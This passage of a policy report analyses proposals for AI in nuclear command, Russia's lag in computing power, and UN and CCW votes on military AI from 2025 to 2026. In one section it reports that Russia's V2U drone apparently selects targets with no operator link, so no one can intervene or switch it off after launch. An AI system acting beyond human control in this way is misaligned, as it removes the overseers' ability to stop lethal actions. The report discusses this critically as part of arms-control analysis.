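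Inspections wouldn't solve this, because a programmer can change code an hour after the inspector leaves, while missiles in silos can still be counted a year later. To check that rivals had kept away from its nuclear AI, a government might also have to tell them where that AI runs, which would give them something close to a list of targets. Cyber operations against nuclear command also have military value, because they could stop a missile before launch. A state that gave them up couldn't be sure that its rival had done the same.

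A more modest version might still work. The P5 could declare early-warning systems and the networks that carry launch orders off-limits, accept that nobody can fully verify the promise, and agree to consult quickly when something looks wrong. A 1971 US–Soviet agreement offers a precedent. It requires each side to notify the other at once of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems if this could create a risk of nuclear war. China might be sympathetic, since according to Saltini it holds that nuclear-weapon states should not use AI-enabled systems to strike each other's strategic assets. The main benefit would be to give a government that found an intruder in its warning network an agreed way to consult the others before assuming that an attack was coming.

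Stefanovich favours the related approach of adding to international conventions and bilateral agreements on preventing incidents. Su and colleagues also suggest rules for behaviour, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. Such rules are easier to check, because a navy can see how close a drone came to its submarine without knowing what software the drone was running.

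### Other proposals for the P5

Saltini's comparison of the five countries suggests that Russian experts want much the same things as experts elsewhere. All five countries want humans in the loop and see value in AI for early warning, intelligence, decision support and communications. They differ more in what they say publicly. Her table of interests covers five uses of AI, and Russia is the only country with no official source listed under any of them. France worries mainly about other countries relying on AI too much. Chinese analysts stress AI's threat to a country's ability to retaliate. Russian authors pay less attention to ethics than Western ones do.

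Saltini also recommends fear-mapping, but Shakirov's paper was part of her project, so this is hardly independent support. She goes further than he does by calling for a moratorium on putting high-risk models, including large language models, into the most sensitive parts of nuclear command until the models are entirely interpretable. That would be a clearer commitment than anything on Shakirov's list, but like non-interference, it would be hard to verify, because no government could easily check what software another had installed.

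Su and colleagues, writing for SIPRI, are closer to Shakirov on risk assessment and testing. They propose that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, perhaps through a UN study, and adapt crisis hotlines to AI. They also propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, none of which they believe is in operation yet. They suggest the ban might have to include every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise call its system conventional. Russia would presumably resist the ban if it covered Poseidon.

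They also report an objection that Shakirov's list doesn't address. Officials from some countries without nuclear weapons fear that a promise to keep humans in control makes it sound acceptable for humans to use the weapons. Because of this concern, a sentence on nuclear decisions was left out of a US-led political declaration in 2023.

### How far governments have taken this up

By October 2025 the P5 had made no formal joint declaration on human control of nuclear decisions, although Su and colleagues think all five had accepted the principle informally. France, Britain and the United States committed to it in a 2022 paper, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed it in November 2024. Experts from the five countries met online in June 2024 to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. That is the closest match to the regular exchanges Shakirov proposes, though it was a single meeting of experts rather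 than a standing process between governments.

Russia was the least committed of the five and had no clear official position on AI in nuclear command. The commander of its Strategic Missile Forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which leaves open whether his view would change if the technology improved. Moscow has also argued that it is too early to discuss frameworks for governing AI because states lack a common understanding. If that is the real obstacle, a glossary would be a good first step toward removing it.

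Bilateral talks had fared worse. After the 2021 Geneva summit, the United States and Russia set up a working group on capabilities with strategic effects, which could have discussed AI, but the United States suspended the dialogue after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Su and colleagues describe no US–Russian agreement on AI in nuclear command. Their account ends before the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it doesn't show whether the five took up any of these ideas that year.

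The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that in late December 2025 the Kremlin finalised an armaments programme for 2027–2036 that envisages using AI in the strategic nuclear forces. Shakirov's proposals on audits and auxiliary systems would be easiest to apply before engineers settle the designs, and some of that design work may now be under way.

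## Russia's computing gap and its votes at the United Nations

Two of Shakirov's October 2025 posts concern Russia's lag in computing power and a draft UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. Evidence from 2026 supports him on the lag, although Russia has got more military use out of small AI systems than the lag would suggest. Russia and the United States both voted against the resolution.

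### Shakirov's post and the article behind it

On 31 October Shakirov recommended an article on drone warfare by Yuri Baluyevsky, chief of the Russian General Staff from 2004 to 2008, and Ruslan Pukhov, who directs a Moscow defence think tank. He called it the most informed Russian take on the subject so far. He soon added that digital warfare would make the strength of states and alliances depend much more on computing power than on control of territory or resources. "Alas," he wrote, Russia "does and will continue to lag behind in this race".

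Shakirov's point about compute is a summary of the article by Baluyevsky and Pukhov, whose English version, *The Digital War Is the New Reality* (2026), contains almost the same sentence. His forecast about Russia is partly his own. Baluyevsky and Pukhov expect Russia to fall behind "in the medium term" because it lacks expertise, production capacity and a large enough market, but they think it has the resources and scientific potential to recover if it acts quickly. Shakirov omits both the medium-term limit and the possibility of recovery.

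Their evidence is stronger for drones than for compute. Because of drones, armies can no longer mass troops or tanks unseen, and by early 2025 drones accounted for more than 70 percent of military casualties, according to Russian statistics. But the most widely used drones are small commercial types, whose success the two authors attribute to cheap parts and network technology. They expect AI to remain secondary for a long time. This evidence shows the value of factories and communications. The claim that compute will outweigh territory is a forecast about more complex systems, which would depend on satellites, sensors and data processing.

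Baluyevsky and Pukhov also expect more computing power to make missile defences much better, which they think may undermine nuclear deterrence. If so, being behind in computing power would give Russia more reason to fear for its missiles. Shakirov's survey found this kind of fear among Russian scholars, but he doesn't connect it to the computing gap in his posts.

### How far behind Russia is

Russia makes no advanced chips. Its companies train AI models on supercomputers they built with older Nvidia chips before the full-scale war in Ukraine, and US sanctions have since halted imports of newer chips, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). German Gref, head of the state-owned bank Sberbank, went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to the best Chinese chips, but the talks were inconclusive. In November Putin told Sberbank's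 AI conference that shortages of electricity, power grids and complex components were becoming bottlenecks in the technological race.

In December 2025, an assessment on a website of the Higher School of Economics, a state university in Moscow, put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, the Jamestown Foundation reports. The admission is credible because Russian officials have a strong incentive to understate the gap.

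The government's AI strategy aims to raise computing capacity from 0.073 exaflop to 1 exaflop by 2030, according to Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Capacity would grow nearly fourteenfold, but the leading countries are expanding too. The figures are also hard to compare with those for foreign data centres, because an exaflop of the rough arithmetic that is good enough for AI models takes far fewer chips than an exaflop of the precise arithmetic that scientists use.

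Whether the lag will last depends on its cause. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames weak property rights, dependent courts and the lack of political competition. He thinks sanctions and emigration made things worse, but research spending as a share of the economy has barely changed since 2010. He notes that the most successful Russian-founded technology companies now work abroad. Nebius, which the founder of Yandex set up in the Netherlands, sells AI computing power to Microsoft. If he is correct, ending sanctions wouldn't close the gap, and Shakirov's flat forecast would look right.

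Kiselev overstates his case, though. He argues that countries where a small circle holds all the power are destined for technological stagnation, but China is a counterexample. Access to chips and the size of the home market probably explain more of the gap than he allows. Chips, at least, could become easier to get. Kazakhstan's president has invited Sberbank and Yandex to expand in his country, where the financial group Freedom Holding is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. A new decree lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. These developments don't give Russian companies a right to those servers, and the armed forces are unlikely to want to process secrets on them. Shakirov's forecast seems likely to hold for the next few years but is much less certain after that.

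The decree also complicates the idea that compute matters more than territory, because a country needs somewhere to put its computers, preferably out of the enemy's reach. Putin signed it after Ukrainian drones targeted Russian data centres and supercomputers.

### What Russia can do without frontier models

A country can put AI to most military uses without leading in the field, which is the best argument against Shakirov's pessimism. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general models, takes a huge number of advanced chips, but a small, finished model that recognises vehicles in a video feed can run on one modest processor on board a drone. Bondar argues that Russia has given up competing to build frontier models and concentrates on such applications. Its developers adapt models that others have published, such as Llama and Mistral from the West and Qwen and DeepSeek from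 China.

Her most striking example is the V2U, an attack drone. Ukrainian engineers who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run AI software but no communication parts that would let an operator control the drone. In combat the drones flew through jamming, chose targets and seemed to coordinate in groups by recognising markings on one another. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. She is right to be cautious, because the evidence comes from Russia's enemy and from wreckage, and an observer on the ground can't easily tell whether a drone chose its target or flew to one loaded before launch.

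Russia has also found a way to spread successful designs. Volunteers and civilian engineers try out new ones, often in garages, and the state pays to mass-produce those that succeed at the front. Private drone schools train operators on new models and pass complaints back to the engineers. This system may matter more for the war than another supercomputer would.

But the approach makes Russia dependent on other countries. Investigators identified 705 AI-related components in Russian drones. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, including 69 percent of the memory and 57 percent of the processors. Chinese companies supplied less than 9 percent of all the components. Most are ordinary commercial electronics, which are hard to keep from a determined buyer. Russian developers also need foreign companies to keep publishing their AI models.

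Shakirov can be right about the race and still give too bleak an impression of its military effects. Russia needs very little compute to build a drone that can find a truck. It would need far more to search satellite images of a whole continent for mobile missile launchers, or to run the kind of missile defence that worries Baluyevsky and Pukhov. The computing gap therefore probably matters less at the front than in the competition between nuclear powers.

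### The resolution on nuclear command systems

On 28 October Shakirov posted about a draft resolution by Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico. He gave no opinion on it, so the post isn't evidence that he supports it. A week earlier he posted about a draft from Singapore on a permanent UN forum for cyber security, which is closer to his usual subject. He has no known writing on the CCW talks, Russian–Chinese cooperation on AI, Russia's AI strategy or ethics code, or the risks of frontier AI.

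The final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, which is not legally binding. The Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this and that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear ...". It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session.

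The resolution's demand is broader than the one Presidents Biden and Xi accepted in 2024, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution would require humans to control the whole command system. A program that discards false radar signals without human approval might be compatible with the Biden–Xi statement but not with the resolution. This is uncertain because the Assembly didn't define "control" or "oversight". *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists both among the questions that states still have to answer.

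The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, adopted three resolutions on military AI that autumn. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) gives the vote tallies for the first two. The tally for the third comes from *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that wants a treaty.

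| Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command systems | 115 | 8 | 44 | Keep humans in control and publish policies on it |
| AI in the military domain | 166 | 5 | 5 | Hold a three-day exchange of views in 2026 |
| Autonomous weapons | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the elements of an agreement in the CCW |

Klare dates both votes to 6 November. That can't be right for the nuclear resolution, because NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reported on 1 November that it had been adopted. The committee probably voted on it on 31 October, when it also dealt with another nuclear resolution.

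The full Assembly adopted the nuclear text on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No state with nuclear weapons voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the nine against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Mennesson and Harjani report that Russia called it premature to discuss the matter in the General Assembly before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Shakirov addressed his eight recommendations to these five states in 2023. They have not made much progress since then, which weakens Russia's argument, and in practice the argument lets them delay a wider debate for as long as they like.

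The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. The objection is fair, since the text mentions benefits for verifying disarmament and reducing risk but none for early warning or communications. Yet a state could publish the policy that the Assembly asked for and still use AI to improve its warning systems. The United States came close to publishing such a policy in May 2026, when it promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for presidential decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. It therefore seems to have objected mainly to the text and the forum.

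### Russia's case against new rules

The United States voted for the first resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024 but against its successor in 2025, which it said might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Russia opposed both. According to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Russian delegate said on 6 November that the text promoted a Western idea of "responsible use" that had no basis in international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), exaggerated the risks of AI and gave non-governmental organisations too large a role. He also saw little value in a separate meeting, since states could hold the same discussion in the UN Disarmament Commission at no extra cost.

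Russia makes its case more fully in two official papers. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it wrote that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing reason for new bans. It said that humans remain responsible for the use of force, but that each state should decide how to exercise control. It called the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons the "optimal forum" because the group decides by consensus and balances humanitarian concerns against defence interests.

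In a working paper for the Geneva exchange of June 2026, Russia said the Disarmament Commission, which includes all UN members, was "ideally suited" to a general dialogue on military AI. It opposed a new working group because the UN is short of money and other forums already deal with the subject. It also argued that "responsible" standards would preserve the lead of certain countries and hold back "undesirable" ones. Russia asked for equal access to AI and rejected discriminatory export controls, as one would expect from a government that can't buy the chips it wants. But being behind can't fully explain Russia's opposition, because the United States, which is ahead, opposes new rules too.

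The argument for the CCW has some merit. A treaty without Russia and the United States would leave out two of the countries whose weapons matter most, and both take part in the CCW talks in Geneva. But because the CCW works by consensus, each of them has a veto. At the annual CCW meeting in November 2024, Russia blocked the rules of procedure and states lost much of a day, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024).

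The objection about cost is weak. UN staff estimated that the three-day AI meeting would cost about $78,000. At the same session, Russia didn't object when the committee adopted Singapore's cyber resolution without a vote, although staff expected the new forum to cost more than $600,000 in 2026. The objection about duplication is stronger for autonomous weapons than for nuclear command, which a convention on conventional weapons doesn't cover.

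Russia's idea of human control is also very broad. Its list of acceptable methods includes testing, operator training, limits on targets or area, and checks during production, so a weapon could count as controlled with nobody watching it. Russia also lists greater reliability as a method of control, but in the same papers it rejects "reliability" as a subjective concept that states shouldn't bring into the talks.

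Even so, the V2U may fall short of this standard. The 2025 submission says that a control system should let a human operator or a higher-level system intervene and, if necessary, switch the weapon off. If the Ukrainian engineers are right that the drone has no link to an operator, probably no one could do that after launch.

### The supporters' reply

The Netherlands and South Korea, which proposed the general resolution, answered that they weren't asking anyone to accept rules yet. The Dutch delegate described a step-by-step process with no fixed endpoint, and the South Korean delegate said the exchange would cover opportunities as well as risks. This is a fairly good answer to the charge that the proposal was premature, since governments that lack a common vocabulary have to meet somewhere to agree on one.

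Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons say that states already have enough to negotiate on. Stop Killer Robots reports that 42 states told the CCW expert group in September 2025 that they were ready to start from its working text. Many supporters favour a two-tier approach, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. They deny bypassing the CCW, since the 2025 resolution calls on the convention's members to complete the work themselves. Informal consultations in New York in May 2025 drew 96 states, though Russia dismissed them as a limited number of states repeating well-known positions.

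Another argument against waiting comes from a joint statement by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, in which they warned that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway", according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

Russia also claims that AI makes weapons more accurate and so protects civilians. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) tests this against the war in Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than in 2024. The article describes Russian crews hunting civilians with drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed. This is strong evidence that better technology doesn't make an army obey the law, but weak evidence against autonomy, because people were steering those drones. It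 also poses a problem for supporters of new rules, because requiring human control wouldn't stop an operator who means to hit a civilian.

### Geneva, June to November 2026

The exchange that Russia and the United States had voted against took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. The United States did not attend, and Russia was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures", according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Other participants' proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill. They reached no consensus, but most thought further consultations would be useful. The talks dealt mainly with conventional war, though many speakers insisted that humans must make decisions on nuclear weapons.

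The CCW expert group finished three years of work on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the final report significantly watered down, but adds that a record number of states supported negotiating binding rules. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This agreement weakens one of Russia's main arguments, that restrictions must wait until states agree on basic terms.

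On 21 November, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The governments left open whether the rules will be binding.

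Russia got much of what it wanted, since it had asked in its June paper for the expert group to continue under a new mandate after 2026. The supporters got a drafting task and a deadline, which they had lacked. If the experts keep to the consensus rule, Russia or the United States can still block a treaty in 2028, but either would have to reject a finished text, which is harder to explain than calling for more discussion.
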